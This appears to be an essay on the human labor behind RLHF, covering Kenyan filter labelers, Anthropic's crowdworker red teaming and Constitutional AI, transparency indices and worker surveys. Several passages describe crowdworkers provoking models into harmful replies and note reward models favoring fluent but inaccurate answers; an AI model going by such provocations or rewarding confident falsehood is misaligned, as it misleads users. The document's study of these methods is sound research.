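| What the trained model puts out | The probability that a text is harmful | A score for how much labelers would like an answer |
| How developers use it | To block answers or remove training text | To train the language model to write better answers |

A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected), so adding 5 to every score would not change its predicted choices. A classifier turns the score s of a single text into a probability, σ(s). Adding 5 to every score there would raise a probability of 0.1 to about 0.94, and the filter would block a great deal of innocent text. The classifier learns where to separate harmful text from harmless text, but it doesn't learn to rank a useful harmless answer above a useless one, as a reward model can.

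A developer could connect the two by including a classifier's score in the reward for reinforcement learning. Markov and colleagues use the phrase "guiding the models towards safer behavior", which could include this method. But neither they nor OpenAI, in its statement to TIME, describes ChatGPT's training that way.

Perrigo didn't make this mistake, since he describes a detector throughout. The mistake credits the Kenyan workers with a reward model they didn't train, and it attributes the $2 wage to the people who ranked answers, though what most of them earned is unknown. The survey may well be right to recommend that researchers not choose people for RLHF just because they are cheap, but the recommendation needs an example from RLHF.

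### Kenyans who worked on chatbot answers

In Scientific American, Hao distinguishes the workers who built OpenAI's filter from others "on a different part of the human labor supply chain", who taught models what a good answer is. Her example is Winnie, a Kenyan woman who worked through Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for labelers. The material wasn't necessarily disturbing, but the work was irregular. When Hao met her, Winnie had been waiting months for a task. When tasks did arrive, she would work for 22 hours straight to earn as much as she could for her children.

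This is the best-documented link between Kenya and RLHF, but the evidence for it is thin. Hao says in the interview that Scale was one of the main contractors for RLHF, but doesn't say which tasks Winnie did or which model they were for. Winnie never knew who the client was, so she couldn't have supplied the missing details. Remotasks also handled unrelated work, so having an account on the platform doesn't prove that a worker ranked answers.

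There is even less evidence that Kenyans worked on InstructGPT. Scale helped recruit its labelers, but none of the 18 who gave their nationality in OpenAI's survey was Kenyan. About half the team didn't answer, so some of the others may have been Kenyan.

404 Media's more recent *'AI Is African Intelligence'* profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labeled pornographic video in Kenya and then worked a second job as the person behind what the outlet calls AI sex bots, writing sexual messages to customers under different personas. He was writing a chatbot's answers, but that isn't RLHF unless somebody used the messages for training, which the article's account of his job doesn't establish.

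### What the Nairobi work changes

Lambert credits RLHF with ChatGPT's success. Hao writes in The Wall Street Journal that people also kept using ChatGPT partly because it seldom produced anything vile. Earlier chatbots had produced vile text soon after release, including Microsoft's Tay in 2016, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda in 2021 and Meta's BlenderBot 3 in 2022. If Hao is right, a history of ChatGPT that mentions only RLHF omits part of the reason it lasted and the people who labeled text for its filter.

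It is hard to say how large that part was, because ChatGPT differed from the earlier chatbots in many ways and OpenAI has not published a test of it with the filter switched off. The filter is also easy to confuse with the model's own refusals. Models usually learn to write refusals from demonstrations and rewards, while a filter checks text that a model has already written. Kantrowitz credits the Nairobi team with ChatGPT's refusals to write explicit scenes, but either safeguard can keep such a scene off a user's screen, so the result alone doesn't show whose labels were responsible.

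The filter's coverage was also uneven across languages. Hao notes that OpenAI did most of its safety work in English, so someone using ChatGPT in Swahili is more likely to get the kind of text that the Nairobi workers had labeled. Markov and colleagues similarly report that only about 5 percent of their training samples were in languages other than English and that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

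Sama's work hardly changes the history of RLHF. By the time its workers read their first passage for OpenAI, the experiments of 2017 to 2020 were over and the first test version of InstructGPT had been in use for ten months. The workers supplied neither demonstrations nor comparisons. Their labels could have affected later RLHF indirectly, since removing toxic text from the training data changes the language model that RLHF starts from, but OpenAI hasn't identified which models were trained on data filtered this way. Lambert's short history leaves out both Sama and the people who ranked answers, and the omission of Sama is much less important.

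### Mathenge and Okinyi

Perrigo's sources were anonymous in January 2023, but by May some of the workers were speaking under their own names. Mathenge had worked in customer service before he joined Sama in 2021. He labeled laser-scanner images for self-driving cars there before Sama moved him to the OpenAI project. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on his team, told Kantrowitz that the work had left him with insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had left him after seeing him change. Sama later said in TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) that nobody had raised such claims with it while the workers were employed there.

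Both men held more senior jobs than the agents who made up most of the teams, so the best-known accounts of the project come from people who supervised or checked the labeling. Their accounts are still the fullest available, and contain pride as well as anger. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he was "very proud" to have helped keep ChatGPT safe, but that he kept asking himself whether his input had been worth what he received in return.

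They became prominent largely through what they did after leaving the project. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* reports that Mathenge was among more than 150 moderators who voted to form a union in May 2023, and that he and three other former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament that July. Later that year, TIME included him as a "labor organizer" in its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. He has since made a film with Okinyi and other former colleagues. In the accompanying text, *Data Workers Organizing*, he writes that the work of many data workers "is never acknowledged."

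TIME added Okinyi to its 2024 list and this time credited the work itself, saying he had helped make ChatGPT a success. The magazine also correctly described the job as labeling text for an algorithm that detects what ChatGPT shouldn't say. But even a well-known worker can be hard to find in the record, as when a transcription service spelled Okinyi's name "Mofat Okini" in the text of the Wall Street Journal podcast.

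## Anthropic, 2022 onward: crowdworkers, then feedback from AI

In November 2021, Anthropic began paying people in the United States to get a chatbot to produce harmful text. OpenAI began sending such text to Sama's workers in Nairobi the same month. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots, had moved to Anthropic by then. The company found most of its labelers on Mechanical Turk, and its researchers call them crowdworkers. In 2022, Anthropic published two papers that depended on crowdworkers' conversations with its models, then a third in which a model made some of the judgments that crowdworkers had made before.

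### Twenty people and most of the data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose labelers much more loosely than OpenAI, which had tested candidates for agreement with its researchers. They invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to talk to a language model with 52 billion parameters. About 20 of these workers produced about 80 percent of the data, so Anthropic's team evaluated only them. The team read samples of their conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that they would also be good judges of the model's answers.

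The group of regulars settled at around 30, roughly half of them from Upwork. Anthropic paid the Upwork contractors by the hour and the Mechanical Turk workers by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more work and finished it faster, and they supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

In the main task, a worker asked the model for help with anything it could do in writing. At each turn the model gave two replies, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. One conversation yielded about four comparisons. Anthropic's workers wrote the prompts as well as choosing between the replies, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had ranked answers mostly to prompts that customers sent.

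In a second task, known as red teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair.

| Model the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing only the replies (usually from 16) that an early reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
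| RLHF models, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The total of about 162,000 comparisons is two and a half times the number in OpenAI's 2020 project. In the last stage, the researchers trained a new reward model and policy on the latest comparisons roughly every week, then gave the workers the new policy. Some workers could also edit a reply, and the researchers recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. The models improved markedly during this stage, but Bai and colleagues warn that the workers had probably improved too, which makes it harder to estimate how much the weekly updates helped.

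### Low agreement, usable data

The researchers and the workers made the same choice on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 examples, which the researchers call poor compared with OpenAI's results. Agreement was 0.26 after the same correction for guesswork applied earlier to OpenAI's figures, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for OpenAI's 2020 labelers.

Anthropic's researchers also had a reason to distrust agreement as a measure of quality. In a trial, workers reviewed one another's conversations, and those who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Choosing between two replies gets harder as a conversation becomes more sophisticated, so dropping workers for disagreeing could have removed some of the most ambitious ones. In 2020, OpenAI's labelers had mostly compared short summaries of Reddit posts, a more uniform task in which disagreement was probably a better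 sign of carelessness.

The workers' choices were good enough to train on. The largest reward model trained on those choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because one person's random mistakes matter less when a model learns from many people. On a separate set of comparisons written by researchers, reward models picked the intended answer 86 percent of the time, while another research group had reported an average human score of 75 percent. Anthropic didn't collect a closely supervised dataset to compare, so these results don't show whether closer supervision would have helped.

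The workers' feedback was weakest on honesty. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In one test, a reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate account of the Electoral College much higher than an admission of ignorance.

### How much the workers were told

Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but their appendix describes more guidance than that suggests. The helpfulness task came with a page of worked examples. One was a reply quoting a $317 fare from Dallas to Atlanta, labeled "a terrible response" because the model couldn't know current prices. The page also included instructions to check specific facts, although the researchers write in the main text that they did not expect much fact-checking. They discussed hard cases every day with regular workers in a Slack channel. One suggestion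 posted there was to ask the model why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to see whether it would object.

Anthropic therefore differed from OpenAI mainly in how it selected and checked workers. However, the red-teaming researchers did let workers judge harm for themselves, deliberately leaving the word "harmful" undefined.

### Paid to provoke

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe this second task in detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their 324 workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk, tried 38,961 times to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. About 50 people made some 80 percent of the attempts. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers estimated that workers could complete at least two sets an hour and so earn $15 to $19, at or above California's minimum wage. Upwork contractors earned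 at least $20 an hour. At the Mechanical Turk rates, all the conversations would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000, which is consistent with the researchers' estimate of at least $60,000.

Unlike Sama's workers, these people could choose their subjects. The instructions warned them about upsetting content, told them to stay within their tolerance for it and encouraged breaks. The researchers took more precautions with a follow-up job, in which Upwork contractors read and rated other people's attempts. These reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the research staff. When the researchers asked how upset the work had made them, the average answer was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This result is reassuring about the reviewers, but it comes from 49 responses by 15 people and can't be generalized to the 307 workers on Mechanical Turk.

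The experts Anthropic consulted had recommended paying for time rather than output, but the company managed this only for the reviewers. On Mechanical Turk, some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to the way the platform rewards speed.

Anthropic used comparisons from the largest batch to train a reward model for harmlessness, which it then used to train its RLHF models. It also published the conversations, identifying each worker only by a number between 0 and 318, so anyone can follow one person's attempts through the dataset without learning who that person was. Later the same year, Anthropic used the workers' attempts to provoke the model in developing a method meant to need fewer workers.

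### Principles in place of comparisons

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier models had often given stock refusals. They also wanted to change a model's goals without collecting new human labels each time. The "constitution" was a list of short principles that the researchers wrote in ordinary English.

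The first stage produces examples for the model to imitate:

1. A model trained by RLHF only to be helpful answers a provocation. Asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' software asks the same model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it writes a critique.
3. The software asks for a rewrite, and the model now advises against the hacking.
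4. The critique and rewrite happen four times in all, each time under one of 16 principles drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh language model on the rewrites, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each provocation. A separate feedback model chooses between them using a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" A reward model is trained on these AI comparisons and on crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

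The feedback model's answer takes the form of a probability. If p is the probability it gives to A, scaled so that A and B add up to 1, the loss for the reward model r becomes

−[p·log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − p)·log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

When a crowdworker makes the choice, p is 1 or 0, and this is the usual RLHF loss. With p = 0.8, the loss is lowest when A scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, above B, so a doubtful label has a milder effect than a confident one. Crowdworkers had also been able to mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers had dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally certain. In a variant where the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it became overconfident. The researchers got better results by holding p between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the ideal gap in scores below about 0.41.

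| Human input in the earlier method | Its place in *Constitutional AI* |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for harmlessness | Replaced by 182,831 comparisons from the feedback model |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | Kept: 135,296 from crowdworkers |
| Provocations | Kept: 42,496 from crowdworkers, plus 140,335 that a model wrote |
| Ordinary requests | Kept: 135,296 from crowdworkers, with 474,300 from a model added for reinforcement learning |
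| Tests of the finished models | Kept: 18,409 comparisons by crowdworkers |

### Without human labels for harm?

Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that they trained the assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", and that "the only human oversight" came from a list of principles. The second claim is wrong for the system as a whole, because people made 43 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The researchers acknowledge later in the paper that they still relied on human labels for helpfulness.

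The first claim is true in the narrow sense that no crowdworker's judgment of which of two replies was more harmful went into the new reward model. But human judgments about harm entered the training in other ways. Workers had written the 42,496 provocations expecting them to produce harmful replies, so the prompts already reflected human judgments about where harm was likely. Some prompts were partial conversations with more than one turn. These probably include replies that a worker had picked as the more harmful of two, because a red-teaming conversation continued from the reply the worker picked.

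The helpfulness comparisons also involved some judgments about harm. The April paper's guidance to workers for that task was that the assistant should politely refuse "something highly inappropriate". This instruction evidently had little influence, because models trained only on helpfulness data became more likely to assist with dangerous requests as training went on. Still, "without human comparisons for harmlessness" would be a more accurate description than "without human labels for harm".

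Crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, but the researchers had changed the instructions since those labels were collected. Workers testing the finished models were told to prefer a reply that explained its refusal over one that dodged the question, provided both were equally harmless. The earlier labels had probably taught the older models to dodge. Because the experiment changed both the source of the labels and the instructions, the improvement may not be due to AI feedback alone. A fairer test would have had crowdworkers make a fresh set of harmlessness comparisons under the new instructions, but the method was designed to avoid that expense.

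In their introduction, Bai and colleagues attribute the older models' evasiveness to crowdworkers who rewarded it. Later, they point to their own instructions to the workers, which explain it better. Having workers choose the more harmful reply at every turn may have made the evasiveness worse, because it produced few examples of a harmful request handled well.

### Who gets credit for a model's values

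Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read 16 short principles and object to one, unlike the tens of thousands of comparisons they replaced, whose combined effect is too large to take in. Using written principles makes training more open, and it also changes who appears to have decided how the model behaves. In ordinary RLHF, a model's values come from many anonymous choices. With a constitution, they seem to come from the people who wrote it, although the paper's detailed statement of contributions doesn't identify them. The researchers describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and write that a wider group should redevelop them.

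One principle in *Constitutional AI* is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Crowdworkers had once relied on their own sense of such a person. In the basic version of the method, a language model that has learned from a vast amount of other people's writing interprets the principle. In the step-by-step version, the feedback model is the helpful assistant, which had learned from crowdworkers' comparisons. The same assistant also wrote the first answers, the critiques and the rewrites. The workers therefore continued to influence how harm was judged after they had stopped judging it themselves, though nobody has measured by how much.

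The two earlier papers thank colleagues and outside experts but not the crowdworkers, even though both papers are about human feedback. The April paper's contribution statement does credit one author with leading "crowdworker evaluation and management". *Constitutional AI*, which is about feedback from AI, thanks the staff and workers of Surge AI, Mechanical Turk and Upwork for "providing most of the data for our research". None of the three papers names a crowdworker.

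Bai and colleagues give another reason to welcome the change, which is that if models can generate provocations, developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for work the researchers call rather unsavory. The researchers also see a risk in this, since companies could release models that few people have observed closely.

### What people still do for Claude

Anthropic's disclosures show that it still uses data from both people and AI for Claude, its commercial model, but it has not published the proportions. The Claude 4 system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" alongside data the company generated itself, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his weblog. The card for the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, gives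 the workers' jobs as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". These jobs are close to those of 2022, so people continued to work on harm at Anthropic after its experiment in doing without human harmlessness comparisons, though the company may now use much of that work for testing.

The instructions have become more specific about which websites workers can use. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet for Surge AI workers who wrote prompts and answers for Claude's RLHF. It listed more than 120 websites they could draw on and more than 50 they had to avoid, allowing Harvard's site but not Stanford's. Tom's Guide suspects the reason was copyright or licensing concerns. If so, the list is weak evidence about the quality of answers Anthropic wanted, but it still shows that people were writing answers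 as well as choosing between them.

Pay can be much higher now. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) covers Project Marlin, in which the vendor Snorkel AI hires software engineers to write prompts for Anthropic's coding tool and compare the code that two models produce. Two contractors said they earned $280 for a task that took about an hour, though some tasks needed further rounds with Snorkel's reviewers. Red teaming on Mechanical Turk had paid $15 to $19 an hour at the pace Anthropic assumed. A summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), puts the number of engineers at about 1,000 and adds that they don't know which version of the model they are judging.

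Many people make comparisons for programming tasks, even though developers can reward a model automatically when its code works. A program can pass every test and still be needlessly complicated. According to one contractor, Project Marlin aimed for simpler code that is easier to maintain, and engineers have to judge that for themselves. With automatic checks available, human feedback in this case seems to have shifted to the qualities those checks miss.

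### Professionals who write the criteria

Software can't check the quality of most work outside programming, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes it good. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows one of these professionals, a former content marketer who uses the name Katya. She and several hundred others worked on a project run by the vendor Mercor, where a single task took hours. They invented requests that users might make of a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal.

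Such a list is called a rubric. In a simple version, another model checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the points. If accuracy is worth 5 points, a clear recommendation 3 and a suitable tone 2, an accurate answer with a suitable tone but no clear recommendation scores 7 out of 10. Reinforcement learning can use that score as a reward, much as it uses the output of a reward model.

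A rubric resembles a constitution in that people write the standard and a model applies it. But Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 general principles to cover every provocation, whereas contractors like Katya write separate criteria for each task, drawing on professional knowledge that the researchers may not have. A rubric consists of the labeler's reasons, which a comparison doesn't record. Writing one therefore gives contractors a better claim to have helped define good behavior than most comparisons do, although a client can still revise or discard what they write.

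The new workforce is also more educated than the word "crowdworker" suggests. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Their work can be just as precarious. Katya's project was canceled without warning within days of her starting. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor clients, but her managers referred only to "the client", so she doesn't know whose model her criteria were meant to train, or whether anyone used them.

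## What sources exist for a history of the labelers

Katya could describe her rubrics in detail but couldn't name the model they were for. Developers' publications name the model but rarely describe the people who helped train it. A historian has to match these incomplete accounts, whose writers mostly had other aims, such as launching a product or winning better pay.

### What developers disclose

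Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, looked for answers to the same ten questions in the public documents on six series of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions include who chose the goals of training, how the developer hired and prepared labelers, how many comparisons it collected and whether it published them. Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, graded each answer from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account.

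All six developer teams aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but about half did not say who had chosen those goals. Information about labelers was scarcer, and most of it came from the first documents in a series.

| Series | Number of comparisons | The people who made them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Given for InstructGPT, not for GPT-4 or later models | About 40 for InstructGPT, with some demographics; nothing later |
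| Claude | About 160,000 in 2022; no later figure | US crowdworkers in 2022, with some demographics; unnamed "data work platforms" later |
| Llama | About 1.4 million for Llama 2; no later figure | Screening tests, but no number or demographics |
| Gemini | None | General statements about diversity and good practice |
| Gemma | None | Nothing |
| Qwen | Unclear | Nothing |

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may be protecting a competitive advantage, but they have also shifted their attention to reasoning and tool use, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on model-generated data. The reason matters to a historian because a short passage on labor could be accurate if AI feedback has replaced most labelers, but could leave out a large workforce if companies are keeping secrets. Press reports on projects such as Stagecraft and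 Marlin show that OpenAI and Anthropic still pay many people, so the lack of a description is poor evidence that no labelers were involved.

Chalkidis calls this lack of disclosure "labor obfuscation", meaning that companies obscure the human work their technology depends on. Chalkidis cites journalists' reports on outsourced alignment work, but one of them, TIME's investigation of Sama, didn't concern RLHF. Chalkidis also misreads the InstructGPT figures and wonders how OpenAI's customers could have supplied comparisons without guidelines or training, when they supplied only prompts. The survey lists the number of comparisons for Qwen as unavailable in one place and implies that it runs to millions in another. It is a good guide to where disclosures are, but a historian should check the original documents.

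### Llama 2, by the numbers

Meta's paper on Llama 2, a family of models released in July 2023, describes its data precisely but is vague about people. According to Chalkidis, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, more than 21 times the number in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. If each took two minutes, roughly the minimum average in that project, the work would take about 47,000 hours, or 23 years for one person working full time. Meta's labelers also wrote the prompts, so the total could easily be higher.

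Each labeler wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Anthropic's researchers had mostly ignored such degrees of preference, but Meta's used them in training. They added a margin, m, to the usual loss:

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m)

A stronger preference gets a larger margin, so the reward model has to put the two scores further apart. Suppose the preferred answer already scores 1 point higher. With no margin, the loss is about 0.31. With an illustrative margin of 1, it rises to about 0.69, and training pushes the scores apart nearly twice as hard. Anyone can therefore use the formula to work out how a labeler's choice of "significantly better" affected training.

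The number of people who made these comparisons is unknown, as are their countries, ages and education. Meta described screening tests of grammar, reading comprehension, writing and judgment on sensitive topics, but Chalkidis notes that these were for the people who wrote demonstrations, and that the people who made the comparisons may not have taken them. The count of comparisons is good evidence of the scale of the work, but it does not show whose preferences Llama 2 learned.

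Later documents contain even less information about labelers. Meta's researchers wrote that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data. The model card for Llama 4, a short document describing the model, mentions "human-generated data from our vendors" but doesn't identify the vendors. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

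### What a transparency score measures

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Three of the indicators concern labelers and other people who produce training data:

- What are the five largest sources of new human-generated data?
- What instructions does the developer give for producing it?
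- How are the workers paid, where do they live and what protections do they have?

InstructGPT would probably have met the first two indicators in 2022, since OpenAI named its recruiting channels and published its instructions. It would have failed the third because OpenAI didn't disclose how much the labelers were paid.

The researchers group these three labor indicators with nine others on how companies acquire data, including web crawling, licensing and synthetic data. IBM met all 12, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer 7. Google and Meta met 4 each, Anthropic 3, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek 2 each. OpenAI met only 1 for o3, the model the researchers scored, so it met at most one of the three labor indicators. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the 12.

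A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has described its labelers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for instructions because the company stated that it had created no new human-generated data for training. A historian then knows not to look for labelers on that model, but the index's most transparent company is a poor source on how labelers work. Wan and colleagues also generally award a point for information that a developer withholds, if the developer explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

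Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This doesn't establish that companies became more secretive about labor, because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Participation is a simpler measure, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Anthropic did not agree, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents, and its score depends partly on what they could find.

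### Contracts, code names and staffing agencies

Workers could fill many of these gaps if they knew which model they had trained and were free to say so. Confidentiality terms, such as those in non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), often stop them from saying so. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* quotes a worker at Digitive, a staffing company that supplies people for Google projects: "You can't give detail because of NDAs, which hurts resumes." Historians therefore lose detail from résumés as well as interviews, and a résumé is one of the few documents in which people ordinarily record what they did and for whom. 404 Media reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning to end such agreements.

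Code names such as Remotasks' "Crab Generation" can hide the client from workers, but they can also help identify it later. Once Business Insider had connected Project Marlin with Anthropic, anyone who remembered working on Marlin could identify the client, even if no manager had mentioned it. Labelers who keep a record of project names may therefore preserve more useful evidence than they realize.

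Subcontracting scatters the evidence across several companies. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to evaluate and improve its AI products. GlobalLogic employs some of the workers itself and hires others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The Nation (2025) describes a GlobalLogic worker named Levario who graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Colleagues from staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much after the agencies took their share.

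To find out which version of a Google model one of these agency workers helped train, a historian might need records from three companies. The agency probably has the payroll, GlobalLogic the task assignments and Google the training records, and no single company can necessarily connect the worker's name to the model. Google also uses many vendors. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, links both Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors of data work.

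Workers at the end of a long chain of employers sometimes still know who the client is. The GlobalLogic workers knew they were working for Google, and one Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the head of Google's rating projects told staff to work faster. But they may not have known which model Google used their ratings for, or whether it used them for training or only for testing.

### Research by the workers themselves

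When employers' records are closed, workers can investigate their work themselves. The Data Workers' Inquiry treats workers as researchers instead of interview subjects, a method its organizers call Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology. A worker identifies an urgent problem, writes the questions, investigates with colleagues at the same workplace and decides how to present the results. The project lists 19 such researchers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. They have produced reports, films, comics, animations and zines (small self-published magazines).

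Some of the results cover events that companies had little reason to document from the workers' side. Okinyi, the former Sama quality analyst, investigated how Kenyan workers fared after Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Roukaya al-Hammada interviewed Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. Alexis Chávez studied how workers were affected when Mechanical Turk paid them in gift cards instead of money. An outside interviewer might not have thought to ask about gift cards, or known that they matter far more in a country with an unstable currency.

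The method is much better for learning how people experience the work than for tracing how their work was used in a model. Workers can describe a task, a pay system or a platform's closure from direct experience, but they have no access to the developer's training records. The project also covers much more than RLHF. Several of the Kenyan inquiries are about social media moderation, and Yasser Yousef Alrayes's film follows a Syrian student who annotates data. A historian has to check what each person labeled before treating their account as evidence about reward models.

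Joan Kinyua, the founding president of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, also contributed to the project. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the AI industry, Kinyua says the association began because workers had nowhere to take complaints. Some worked for a month without pay. Official discussions of platform workers usually covered drivers and couriers but not data labelers. A visit by a German workers' council encouraged Kinyua and her colleagues to organize.

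Much of what she asks for would also help historians. She wants to know who she works for, what technology she is helping to make and what it is meant to do. "They do not know me. I do not know them," she says of the companies that receive her work. A colleague at the organization Tech for Animals knows these things and takes part in decisions there, which suggests that labelers don't have to be kept uninformed.

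Kinyua also says that a Kenyan law passed in 2024 allows workers to sue the outsourcing company but not the technology company it serves. If she is right, lawsuits may reveal the outsourcing company's internal documents but not those of the technology company, which knows what the labels were for.

The association represents content moderators and transcribers as well as data labelers, and Kinyua says that such work has existed for a decade. This is credible for data work in general, but Kenyans are unlikely to have been ranking chatbot answers for that long, since hardly anyone was doing that before 2019.

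### A survey of 160 American workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has the most detailed figures on data workers in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with the advocacy organization TechEquity. They surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

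The median hourly wage was $15, the minimum that Savreux had reported in 2023. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

Several of the headline figures need some care.

| Reported result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| Annual earnings of $22,620 | The median wage times the median of 29 paid hours, for all 52 weeks of the year |
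| 87 percent regularly get tasks they aren't trained for | 46 percent said this happened at least weekly; most of the rest said at least monthly |
| 86 percent worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | The shares who worry "often" and "sometimes" add up to 89 percent |
| 73 percent believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point | Only the 22 people who had calculated their effective hourly pay |

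The sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The organizers posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the form from TechEquity and AWU-CWA, said the results would help organizations "build worker power." People with grievances or union ties were probably more likely to respond. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a result of 66 percent, and that margin doesn't account for who chose to take part. The organizers also conclude that American workers face conditions similar to those of workers in poorer countries, but they surveyed nobody outside the United States.

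The respondents also did many kinds of work. Kirn Gill II, a Telus worker in Missouri, compares the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. These comparisons evaluate a search engine, although they look much like those used for a reward model. Others rated chatbot answers, moderated content or wrote technical documents. The published percentages don't separate these kinds of work, so the $15 median is not a wage for RLHF alone.

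For a history of RLHF, the most useful results concern time and instructions. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to finish each task within an estimated time, and more than half of them felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Another worker, who had a business background, said that reviewers without business expertise had marked down correct answers and that managers discouraged appeals.

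These accounts make it plausible that deadlines affected the data, for example by leading labelers to judge long answers by their opening lines. OpenAI's researchers suspected a similar shortcut in 2019, when labelers favored copied summaries. But the survey contains no labels, so it can't show how many were wrong or whether the vendors filtered out the bad ones. A developer could test the effect of deadlines by giving two groups of labelers the same comparisons with different time limits.

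The organizers also document a change in Google's instructions to raters of Gemini's answers. Raters had been encouraged to skip specialized material they didn't understand, but in late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they did understand. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about pressure because the change has a date, applied to many raters and affected which judgments entered the data. It doesn't establish that Gemini became less accurate as a result.

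### Books that start from the workers

Two recent books use such testimony in larger accounts of how AI came about. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao compares companies such as OpenAI to colonial empires. She argues that they take data and other resources that aren't theirs, rely on cheap labor, and justify their expansion as a benefit to humanity. She therefore treats labelers in Kenya and Venezuela as part of the same story as OpenAI's executives and researchers, whereas Lambert's textbook separates labor from invention.

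*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by the academics James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, describes AI as an "extraction machine" that turns human labor, creative work and natural resources into profit. It focuses less on a single company than on the people who do the work, and each chapter covers one role, including an annotator, an engineer, an artist and a warehouse worker. In their account, AI is the product of a global division of labor, so a history limited to laboratories would miss most of the people involved.

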